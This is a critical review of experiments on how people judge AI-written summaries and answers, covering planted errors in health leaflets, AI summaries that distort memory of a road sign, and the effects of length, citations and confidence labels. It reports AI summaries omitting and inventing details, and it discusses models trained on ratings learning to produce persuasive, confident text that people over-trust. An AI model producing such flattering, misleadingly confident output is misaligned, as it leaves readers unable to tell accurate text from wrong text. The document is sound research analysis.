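The 338 participants in experiment 1 were students on a business course who received extra credit. The 563 in experiment 2 were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who earned 50 cents each. The workers were better educated (73% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification), and about a fifth had studied health or medicine.

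Ahmed and colleagues call their subject "trust calibration", but their agreement ratings test discrimination, and only by comparing groups of readers. Nobody rated both a correct and an incorrect text, so the results don't show how many readers would have trusted the correct one more.

### Trust in the text and trust in AI tools

The statements that made up the trust score changed between the experiments.

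| Statement | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "The GenAI-generated information is trustworthy" | Counted | Asked, then dropped |
| "The GenAI's output is accurate" | Counted | Counted |
| "The GenAI is well prepared to handle public health data" | Counted | Counted |
| "I trust AI tools" | Not asked | Counted |
| "AI tools are trustworthy" | Not asked | Counted |

For experiment 2, the researchers dropped two of the six statements because they were only weakly related to the others. This is standard practice in building scales, but here it removed the statement about whether the information was trustworthy, one of only two about the text itself. The researchers kept the two general statements, although a reader who finds a wrong dose in one leaflet has little reason to change their opinion of all AI tools.

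The general statements may have hidden a larger effect. If the planted errors lowered agreement with "The GenAI's output is accurate" by 0.8 points and did not affect the other three statements, the average of the four would fall by 0.2, almost exactly the difference in experiment 2. Separate results for each statement would show whether this happened.

The researchers also did not check whether participants had noticed the errors. They thought that asking would contaminate the trust ratings, but they could have avoided this by asking afterwards. Without this check, a difference of 0.2 is hard to interpret. One reader in ten may have noticed the errors and lowered their rating by two points, or everyone may have noticed them and hardly cared. Readers would need help with checking in the first case, but such help would make little difference in the second.

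### Bold type

Highlighting did not change average trust. In experiment 2, the estimated difference between texts with and without bold type was 0.013 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.101, so any overall effect was probably no larger than a tenth of a point.

Average trust is a poor test of highlighting, though. If bold type works as the researchers hoped, it should lower trust in incorrect texts by drawing attention to errors, and it might raise trust in correct ones. These effects could cancel out in the average. Detecting them requires comparing the gap in trust between correct and incorrect texts with and without bold type, but the published regression table has no term for that comparison. It does have a term for whether highlighting helped dependent readers in particular to distinguish the texts, and the result was not significant in either experiment. Ahmed and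 colleagues conclude that highlighting is not enough to counteract the effect of dependency. That conclusion is reasonable for this kind of bold type, but the experiments do not show whether it helps readers in general.

### Learned dependency on AI

Ahmed and colleagues define *learned dependency* as habitual reliance on AI that grows through repeated use, often at the expense of independent thinking. They measured it by asking participants how much they agreed with a set of statements, 6 in experiment 1 and 17 in experiment 2. More dependent participants gave higher trust scores in both experiments, and their trust differed less between correct and incorrect texts.

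In experiment 2 the fitted gap in trust between correct and incorrect texts was:

gap = 0.203 − 0.459 × *D*

Here *D* is a participant's dependency score minus the average score. The gap is zero when *D* = 0.203 / 0.459, or about 0.44.

| Dependency score | Fitted gap in trust (correct minus incorrect) |
|---|---|
| 1 point below average | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.20 |
| 0.44 points above average | 0 |
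| 1 point above average | −0.26 |

The gap disappears at a dependency score 0.44 points above average, which is not an unusual score. The widths of the published confidence intervals imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.74 points. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, 27% of the participants scored higher than that 0.44-point mark. Because the estimate of the mark is imprecise, the share could be between about a fifth and two fifths.

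The last row of the table implies that very dependent readers trusted the altered texts more than the correct ones, which is hard to believe. The regression fits a straight line, so if the gap in trust shrinks quickly among less dependent readers and then levels off at zero, the line will still continue below zero. A ceiling effect may also distort the result, because the fitted trust scores of very dependent readers were close to 5, the top of the scale.

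The gap closes because trust rises faster for incorrect texts, by about 0.82 points with each additional point of dependency, compared with 0.36 points for correct ones. Dependent readers may check less, which would produce this pattern. But some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and they would score high on both the dependency and trust scales and respond less to errors even if they hardly ever used AI. Ahmed and colleagues found that at most 1% of participants gave the same answer to every statement on a scale, which rules out the crudest form of careless answering but not a milder tendency to agree.

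The trust and dependency scales may not measure different things. In experiment 1, their scores were too strongly correlated to pass the usual test for this. In experiment 2 they passed, with a correlation of 0.64 against a limit of 0.68. Saying "I trust AI tools" is close in meaning to saying that one depends on them, so part of the link between dependency and trust may come from asking nearly the same question twice. This is less of a problem for the finding about discrimination, because an overlap between the scales would not by itself shrink the gap between correct and incorrect texts.

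The experiments didn't vary how much participants depended on AI, so they can't show that dependence makes people worse at telling accurate summaries from inaccurate ones. People who dislike checking details may both use AI more and overlook more errors.

### Comparing the two experiments

The published coefficients for accuracy are 2.107 in experiment 1 and 0.203 in experiment 2. Taken at face value, these would mean that the students were about ten times as sensitive to errors as the online workers, even though the workers' incorrect texts contained twice as many errors. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers coded dependency.

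When a regression includes an interaction between accuracy and dependency, the coefficient for accuracy is the gap in trust for a reader whose dependency score is zero. Nobody can score zero on a scale from 1 to 5, so researchers usually subtract the average from every dependency score first (*mean-centring*), which makes zero the score of an average reader.

Ahmed and colleagues write that they centred dependency in both experiments, but the figures for experiment 1 do not fit this. The coefficient of 2.107 has a confidence interval from 1.337 to 2.878, which implies a standard error of 0.39. For two groups of 169 people, the standard error of a difference in averages is

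√(1/169 + 1/169) × *s* = 0.109 × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings. A standard error of 0.39 would require *s* to be 3.6. But ratings between 1 and 5 can't have a standard deviation above about 2, which they reach only if half the participants answer 1 and the other half answer 5.

The wide interval makes sense if the researchers left the dependency scores uncentred, because the estimate would then be for a reader with a score of 0, which is too far from the data to estimate precisely. The interval widths imply an average score of about 2.5, so the gap for an average student would be 2.107 − 0.399 × 2.5, or about 1.1 points. In experiment 2, the interval is as narrow as centring would make it, so 0.203 seems to describe an average reader.

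Adding up the other terms of each regression for a typical participant gives a rough estimate of the trust scores. The figures marked "about" are calculated this way from the published coefficients and are not averages the researchers reported.

| | Students (experiment 1) | Online workers (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered places in each incorrect text | 3 | 6 |
| Published coefficient for accuracy | 2.107 | 0.203 |
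| Gap for a reader of average dependency | about 1.1 | 0.20 |
| Trust in incorrect texts | about 2.8 | about 4.1 |
| Trust in correct texts | about 3.9 | about 4.3 |

If this is right, the real difference between the experiments is roughly fivefold. The general statements about AI tools could explain much of it, since they made up half of the workers' scale and none of the students'. The workers were paid 50 cents, and some may also have read less carefully. The students' trust varied between discharge texts, and the fifth text scored 0.61 points lower than the first regardless of planted errors. The workers' ratings of the five texts differed by less than 0.1 points, as expected if they were rating AI in general or skimming.

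The workers gave texts with six altered medical details an average trust score of about 4.1, so a trust score can be misleading on its own. A company testing a product without a correct version for comparison might well have reported that score as high trust.

The coding also affects the finding about dependency. With uncentred scores, dependency weakened discrimination in experiment 1 but did not quite remove it, since even a student with the maximum dependency score of 5 would have trusted the correct text 0.11 points more (2.107 − 0.399 × 5). The evidence for this effect is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives a p-value below .001 for the interaction, but the results table gives .008, which is the value that fits the confidence interval.

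### Summaries of a remembered event

When people read a summary of something they experienced, such as a meeting, they often have only their memory to check it against. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested what happens when such a summary is wrong.

The researchers first checked how often AI summaries of a video contain errors. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the material as two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The clips were nearly identical, but one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual and neutral summaries of at least 300 words, five times per model for each clip. Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. On average, they left out 51.6% of the central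 details, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Twelve added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles.

The document sample consisted of two versions of one event, and the researchers used a single prompt, so these figures are not a general error rate for video summaries. Asking for 300 words about 25 seconds of simple animation may also have led the models to invent details, but it can't explain why they left out the collision, since they had plenty of room to mention it.

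In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and then answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip. The critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Some participants read a summary with the right sign, others one with the wrong sign. The researchers made the misleading versions by replacing sentences in AI-generated summaries with sentences from other AI outputs. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one plausible planted error, not of errors the models made themselves.

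Among participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6% answered the critical question correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, a difference of 38.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 29 to 48 points if the 328 people who passed the attention checks were evenly split between the two groups.

The group that scored 44.8% may have done no worse than guessing, although SmarterArticles calls the result "worse than a coin toss". With about 164 people in the group, the Wilson interval is 37% to 52%, which includes 50%. Both groups read a summary, so the 38.8-point difference between them combines the harm from the wrong sign with the help from the right one. A third group with no summary would have shown how well people remembered the sign unaided.

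A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a memory changed. A participant who never noticed the sign, or had forgotten it by the next day, could reasonably have relied on the summary. Almost everyone (96.6%) remembered whether the scene took place by day or by night, which shows that they had watched the clip, but a road sign is much easier to miss. Both explanations matter for the question of trust, because whether the summary altered participants' memories or filled a gap in them, they ended up with a false belief about something they had seen.

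The effect also occurs without AI. In 1978 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues published experiments with 1,242 participants, who saw slides of an accident and then received misleading information, such as a yield sign in place of a stop sign. According to SmarterArticles, the information impaired memory more when participants received it just before the memory test than when they received it immediately after the slides. Sim and colleagues' participants also read the summary just before the test, the timing that had produced the larger effect.

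### Stated trust and false memories

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), this made no difference to how often participants accepted the false detail. Their familiarity with AI and how much they said they trusted it made no difference either.

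People who said they distrusted AI were therefore not noticeably less likely to accept the false detail. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that students often followed an assistant whose reliability they had rated poorly. But the trust measure covered AI in general, not the summary participants had just read. Someone can distrust AI and still find a particular summary convincing, so the experiment does not show whether people who accepted the false detail had trusted the summary more than others did.

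The experiment's failure to find a difference between the labels is also weaker evidence than Neuroscience News implies when it says the AI label offered "zero cognitive defense". If half the participants saw each label, the experiment could measure the difference between the labels' effects only to within about 19 percentage points in either direction. It could easily have missed a reduction in the damage from 39 points to 25.

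An earlier experiment found that misleading summaries had a much smaller effect. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then read an honest or misleading summary of it, discuss it with an honest or misleading chatbot, or do neither. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, misleading summaries produced only slightly more false memories than the honest and control conditions, and the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot had the strongest effect, and the people who talked to it were the least confident in what they remembered.

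The two results are compatible. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had only about 36 people in each of their five conditions, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. They also counted false memories of an article, while the 38.8-point figure comes from one question about one visual detail. Further experiments would be needed to establish how well that figure applies to other details.

### Having the source in view

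Readers judging a summary may have the source in front of them, remember it, or never have seen it. None of these experiments varied this while keeping the summaries the same, and Ahmed and colleagues measured trust while Sim and colleagues measured memory, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared. The information readers had for judging the summaries in each situation can still be compared.

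Readers who can see the source can detect any error in a summary, including an omission, if they compare the two. Ahmed and colleagues' students seem to have done so often enough that their ratings of accurate and flawed summaries differed by about one point. The online workers had the same opportunity and twice as many errors to find, yet their ratings hardly differed. Some of Do and colleagues' participants likewise overrated the half-wrong Beyoncé answer.

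Readers who rely on memory can detect only errors about things they noticed and still remember. Most people would presumably reject a summary that turned the red car into a bus. But the summary was often the clearest information readers had left about the road sign, so memory was a poor check on it. Police officers are in this position when they review a report that software drafted from their body-camera recordings. Sim and colleagues warn that human reviewers, whom institutions expect to correct the AI's mistakes, may instead come to remember the mistakes as fact.

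Readers who never saw the source have only the summary and their own knowledge to judge by. A summary that mentions a yield sign is accurate about one of the clips and wrong about the other. Someone who had seen neither clip would have no reason to trust the same text more in one case than in the other, so their ratings could not track its accuracy. The same is true of a discharge leaflet in which someone has replaced one plausible dose with another, and of the wrong but believable cargo figure in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment.

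Most people who read AI summaries are probably in the third position. They usually read the summary instead of the source, and many don't follow a link to the source even when there is one, so providing a citation is not equivalent to showing the source beside the summary. *First Impressions*, a 2026 study of AI summaries of customer reviews, cites research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that came after it.

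Both of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments therefore made errors easier to find than they normally are. The researchers acknowledge that a side-by-side display differs from the way people usually look for health information. Without the original instructions, the gap between correct and incorrect texts would probably have been smaller, and for medically plausible errors it might have disappeared. Real patients have one advantage over the participants because the instructions are about them. Someone who has taken the same tablet every morning for years may notice that a leaflet says to take it twice a day, although a patient with a first prescription would not.

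## How length, citations and confidence labels change trust

Readers who cannot compare an AI-written text with its source have to judge it by other cues, such as its length, its citations or a "high confidence" label. Researchers have tested these cues mostly on AI answers to questions, not on summaries. A question usually has a known correct answer, so an experiment can show whether a cue raises trust in right answers, wrong answers or both. A summary contains many statements, some of which may be wrong, so the effects measured on answers may differ in size for summaries.

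### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam-style multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered trivia questions in a few words. In the first experiment, 122 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

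Users don't normally see a model's confidence, but researchers can extract it. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

To measure calibration, they sorted the judgements into bins by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were correct. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the size of each bin:

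ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of judgements in bin *m*, *N* is the total number, confₘ is the average confidence in the bin and accₘ is the share correct. A perfectly calibrated person scores 0. In the earlier example, Reader B gave seven correct summaries 90% and three incorrect ones 60%, so B's ECE is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 0.25. This is larger than B's average overconfidence of 0.11 because, in ECE, underconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel overconfidence in another.

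The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer received higher confidence, with ties normally counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Reader B scores 1, while Reader A, who gave every summary 70%, scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the *discrimination gap* is the difference between their AUCs. People's calibration error was much larger than the model's for all three models. On the GPT-3.5 questions, people's stated confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.29), and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error was overconfidence.

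| Model | Questions | Model's AUC | People's AUC | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, people would have put more confidence in the right one about 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' own probabilities. The true gap between people and models may be a little smaller if the researchers applied the formula printed in the paper literally. The formula gives no credit for ties, which lowers people's score more than the models' because people repeat round numbers far more often than models repeat a probability.

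The overconfidence also depends on the questions. The researchers chose them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so many were hard, and the models answered 50% to 63% correctly. Someone who is 80% confident in every answer is 30 points overconfident if the model is right half the time, but perfectly calibrated if it is right 80% of the time. Newer models are right more often, so people's calibration error may have shrunk even if they are no better at judging answers.

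Discrimination does not improve automatically in this way, and a test on a newer model gave similar results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people to accept or reject answers that DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model, had given to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. For yes-or-no judgements, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. It was 0.53 for participants who saw only the answer and between 0.57 and 0.61 for those who also saw some form of explanation. As in the multiple-choice experiments, the problems were too hard for most participants to solve, so neither study shows how well people judge answers on subjects they know.

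### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations in their second experiment, which had 179 different participants. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long, even though the answers were the same. The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the short, nine-word ones, and the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

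Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality. Length can be a sensible guide with people, since someone who knows nothing about a subject often struggles to talk about it for long. It fails with a language model, which can produce a hundred fluent words in support of any answer. Participants may instead have read carefully but found nothing they could check. An expert could find a mistake in a long explanation that a short answer would not reveal, but the experiment had too few experts to test this.

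Developers often train models on people's preferences between pairs of outputs, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. Steyvers and colleagues propose this as one reason why models' explanations are more convincing than the models' own probabilities justify. If they are right, training on ratings is partly why ratings are unreliable, because models learn to write the kind of text that people rate highly.

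Length is a more ambiguous cue in a summary than in an explanation. A longer summary can include more of the source's main points, so readers have some reason to expect fewer omissions, but it also contains more statements that could be wrong.

### Citations

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it can also raise the trust of readers who never follow it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each, on any subject, and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five numbered citations after each answer. For about half of those shown citations, the numbers led to relevant web pages, while for the rest they led to random pages that the system had found for other people's questions. Participants could see the web address by hovering over a number.

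Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. A relevant "[1]" looks the same as a random one until someone moves the mouse over it, and participants did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). The difference in trust between relevant and random citations must therefore come from the participants who checked. Of the participants who saw citations, 42% checked at least one, and some of them may have found an irrelevant link and then trusted later answers less.

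When people looked at random citations, the trust advantage disappeared. Their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Looking at citations was also associated with lower trust in general. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that distrustful people check more, but some participants may have lost trust because of what they found.

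The experiment can't show whether trust tracked accuracy, because nobody assessed how accurate the answers were. The researchers' software found the "valid" citations by searching Google for the text of each finished answer and attaching the top results, so a cited page could be on the right subject without supporting the claim. The analysis of citation count also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, though each person gave ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

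Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment on texts closer to summaries. The texts were nine AI Overviews, which Google's AI writes above search results, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Each of the 4,927 American participants read all nine in one of several designs. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each text seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged these ratings.

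Adding clickable references raised this score by 0.09 points. An effect this small is detectable only in a very large sample and hardly matters for any single reader. In some of the texts, the researchers replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link. The score fell by 0.02 points, which could be due to chance, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of much more than 0.05. Participants seem not to have noticed the faulty link, which they could discover only by clicking on it. The other links still worked.

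The experiment varied the quality of the links but kept each text's wording, and therefore its accuracy, the same. Two of the nine texts accidentally contained real errors. The one on government policies to fight inflation recommended higher public spending and lower taxes, which are measures against *deflation*, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Inflation was one of only three subjects on which references clearly raised trust. A single text can't establish a pattern, but here the references made people trust a wrong text more, even though they could have spotted the error from the cited article's title. A later section covers audits of how often the pages cited in real search summaries fail to support the text.

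### Highlighting and other people's ratings

Li and Aral also tested *uncertainty highlighting*. They marked a statement green if they had found a valid reference for it and orange if they had found conflicting evidence online. Participants learned that orange meant Google had found either content that differed from the statement or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Trust was 0.34 points lower for texts with only orange marks than for texts with both colours. If the two versions were about equally common, nearly all of the loss came from the orange-only texts.

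Participants were probably right to trust text with orange marks less, since the marked statements were disputed. But they gave one rating for the whole text, so it is unclear whether they doubted only those statements. Separate ratings for each statement would show this.

Other experiments with highlighting have had different results. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) cite two in *When Should I Trust This?*. In one, by Do and colleagues, highlighting statements by how factual they were raised trust and made answers easier to check. In the other, highlighting the uncertain parts of an output made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. The effect on average trust therefore seems to depend on whether the highlighting mostly reassures readers or mostly warns them.

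A cue unrelated to the text affected trust more than references did. Li and Aral told some participants that a certain percentage of users had found AI-generated information on the subject helpful. The percentage was random, either between 65 and 95 or between 5 and 35. People who saw a low number trusted the text 0.21 points less than those who saw a high one. If a company displays the share of thumbs-up clicks beside its summaries, high early ratings could raise later users' trust even if nobody has checked the summaries.

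### Confidence labels before and after the truth is known

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or seriously wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw source icons, a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

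On average, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the average was 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. The indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Its effect did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers, so it did not help people tell them apart. Participants also rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, whether the dose given was correct or dangerous.

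The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right and asked about trust again. The difference in trust between right and wrong answers grew from only 0.08 standard deviations to 1.94. Trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer had been right and fell by 1.42 when it had been wrong. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust.

People naturally distrust an answer after a researcher tells them it is wrong, but the second result still rules out one explanation for the first, that trust scales are too crude to register accuracy. If they were, the ratings would have stayed close together after the announcement too. They moved apart by almost two standard deviations, so the problem was that participants had not known which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues found something similar for reliance. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation,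 the quality of an AI assistant's advice had a stronger effect on how often they followed it.

The labels had an effect until participants received the announcement. Readers of AI summaries rarely get such an announcement and are usually in the position participants were in before it, so the effect's disappearance should not reassure designers.

Warren and colleagues recommend cautious labels, partly because trust fell further when a wrong answer was labeled high-confidence. But trust had also started higher with that label, so the larger fall may only have undone the initial rise. Their eight interviews give a better reason for caution. Some people took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate or came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, so she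 would not need to.

### Explanations that argue for the answer

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), AI-written explanations raised trust and made people worse at detecting errors. The task was similar to checking a summary. An AI had extracted five pieces of information, including the main finding and the recommended actions, from each of three articles about threatened animals. The researchers replaced about 30% of the extracted information with plausible false answers, for example changing a study's location from "Scotland" to "Alberta, Canada". The 162 participants judged each answer using the full article, three passages retrieved from it, or an AI-written explanation.

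Most of the harm did not show up in overall accuracy. Participants judged 86% of the answers correctly with the full article and 81% with the explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. But someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%, because 70% of the answers were right. The table separates right answers from wrong ones and adds the results of Palod and colleagues, whose participants saw equal numbers of each. The figures for Irons and colleagues are calculated from their published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

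| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Irons and colleagues* | | | |
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points |
| Three passages from the article | 84% | 19% | 65 points |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 points |
| *Palod and colleagues* | | | |
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
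| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

In the first experiment, participants given an AI explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Their trust in the AI that had produced the answers averaged 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those given the article. This group had the highest trust and was the worst at detecting errors, but its members were as sure of their judgements as everyone else.

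The design made these explanations especially misleading. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. People who believe that someone has checked an answer have good reason to accept it. The group with explanations also had no access to the article, while the readers they were compared with could see at least part of it, so the experiment doesn't show how an explanation would affect people who also had the article.

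Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations arguing only for the model's answer, and displays of its reasoning, persuade people without informing them, but their figures do not support this. Participants who saw a one-sided explanation accepted slightly more wrong answers than those who saw only the answer (58% against 54%), but they accepted many more right ones, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Seeing the full reasoning did not change how often participants accepted wrong answers. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47%) among people who saw no explanation.

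None of these differences is firm. The 25 participants in each condition judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 14 percentage points between two conditions in the share of wrong answers accepted. In the last column, chance could produce a difference of about 20 points.

Participants found one-sided explanations helpful in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for two-sided explanations and 57% for the model's full reasoning. When they called the full reasoning helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be correct, although only half of all the answers in the study were correct. A developer who chose between these designs by satisfaction ratings would pick the one-sided explanation, the design with which participants accepted wrong answers most often.

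### The case for each design

A cue that raises trust equally in right and wrong answers can bring average trust closer to a system's accuracy, but only a cue that affects trust in them differently helps people tell them apart. The best evidence is for showing people the relevant part of the source. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people shown three passages told right answers from wrong ones as well as people with the whole article did, and took 33 seconds per answer instead of 46. They were somewhat too suspicious, rejecting about one right answer in six. They also seemed to do slightly worse than people with the full article on answers that drew on several parts of the text, as summaries usually do. Since the software chose passages that shared words with the answer, this method would not reveal what a summary had left out.

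Confidence labels can also improve discrimination if the confidence is justified. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers much less when the explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers reanalyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. They chose the thresholds for a match using the same data, which may exaggerate the improvement, but they report similar results with other thresholds.

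Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested confidence labels that matched the correctness of AI advice and labels that didn't. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. When right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice. When the labels were reversed, it rose by 2 points. Each puzzle came with the same kind of advice for every participant, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of this contrast.

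People rated the advice as only slightly more useful when its confidence labels were right (2.21 out of 4) than when they were reversed (2.09). The level of confidence mattered much more, with advice labelled high confidence scoring 2.48 and advice labelled low confidence scoring 1.87. Developers who relied on usefulness ratings would therefore have an incentive to make a system sound confident, but little incentive to make its confidence accurate.

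Real labels would fall between these two extremes. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so even if people had adopted the model's confidence exactly, they would have trusted a wrong answer more than a right one in nearly a quarter of comparisons between the two. In a multiple-choice test, a model assigns a single probability to the letter it chooses. A summary has no equivalent number, and one label for the whole text would not show which sentence to doubt. Labels for individual statements avoid this problem, but they can't show what the summary left out.

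Being better at telling right answers from wrong ones does not always lead to better decisions. When the wording of answers matched the model's confidence, participants in the multiple-choice experiments recognised doubtful answers more often, but their own answers were no more accurate because they didn't know what to choose instead. Someone who doubts a sentence in a summary can check it if the source is available, so a warning is most useful next to a link to the source.

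The main argument for citations is that they let readers check the sources, even though most readers don't and citations have only a small and indiscriminate effect on trust. The minority who do check can report errors for everyone else, provided that the links lead to the pages the text is based on. Two-sided explanations have a similar appeal because they give readers an objection to investigate, but so far the evidence that they work better than other explanations comes from one small experiment.

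A cue that raises trust in right and wrong answers alike can still help when people trust an accurate system too little. Suppose that 95 of 100 answers are right, and that people accept right and wrong answers at the rates Palod and colleagues found. Without an explanation, they would reject 38 right answers and accept about 3 wrong ones. With a one-sided explanation, they would reject only 25 right answers and still accept about 3 wrong ones. If half the answers were wrong, the same explanation would lead people to reject 7 fewer right answers but accept 2 more wrong ones, which could do more harm than good if the answers were about doses of medicine. A designer who wants to raise trust in this way therefore needs to know how accurate the system is and how much harm its errors do, and trust ratings don't measure either.

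## Plain-language summaries of research: ratings, comprehension and errors

Plain-language summaries explain research, often medical research, to people without scientific training. They are useful for studying trust because researchers can ask readers to rate a summary, test what they understood and have experts compare it with the original. HIET-1, a randomised trial that used all three methods, found that readers trusted AI-assisted summaries about as much as human-written ones. But experts had corrected the AI-assisted summaries beforehand, so the trial could not show how readers would respond to errors.

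### The HIET-1 trial

Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, report the results of HIET-1, the University of Galway trial in which only one of the five trust statements was directly about accuracy. In September 2025, 453 adults from the online panel Prolific completed the trial, each reading summaries of the same three reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses evidence on medical treatments. Of these participants, 228 read summaries written with the help of ChatGPT, and 225 read the versions Cochrane had published, which people had written without AI. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about each summary and rated their trust from 1 to 5.

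Devane and colleagues' 2025 protocol called for AI-assisted summaries of reviews newer than the model's training data, so that the model could not have already learned their content. The model received each review but not Cochrane's own summary of it. Two experts then checked the draft for completeness, accuracy and clarity, and the team could revise it up to three times. According to the ISRCTN registry, a patient or member of the public also reviewed the text for clarity.

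HIET-1 was a *non-inferiority trial*. An ordinary comparison asks whether two averages differ, and a small study can easily fail to find a difference that exists. A non-inferiority trial asks whether the new version is worse by more than a *margin*, the largest loss the researchers are willing to accept, which they set in advance. If higher scores are better, the new version passes when

lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for (AI-assisted − human-written) > −margin

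| Outcome | AI-assisted | Human-written | 95% confidence interval for the difference | Margin | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 88.9% | 89.0% | −1.9 to 2.0 points | 10 points | Yes |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | −0.04 to 0.18 | 0.5 | Yes |
| School grade needed to read the text | 8.20 | 8.38 | Upper limit 1.72 | 1 grade | Not shown |

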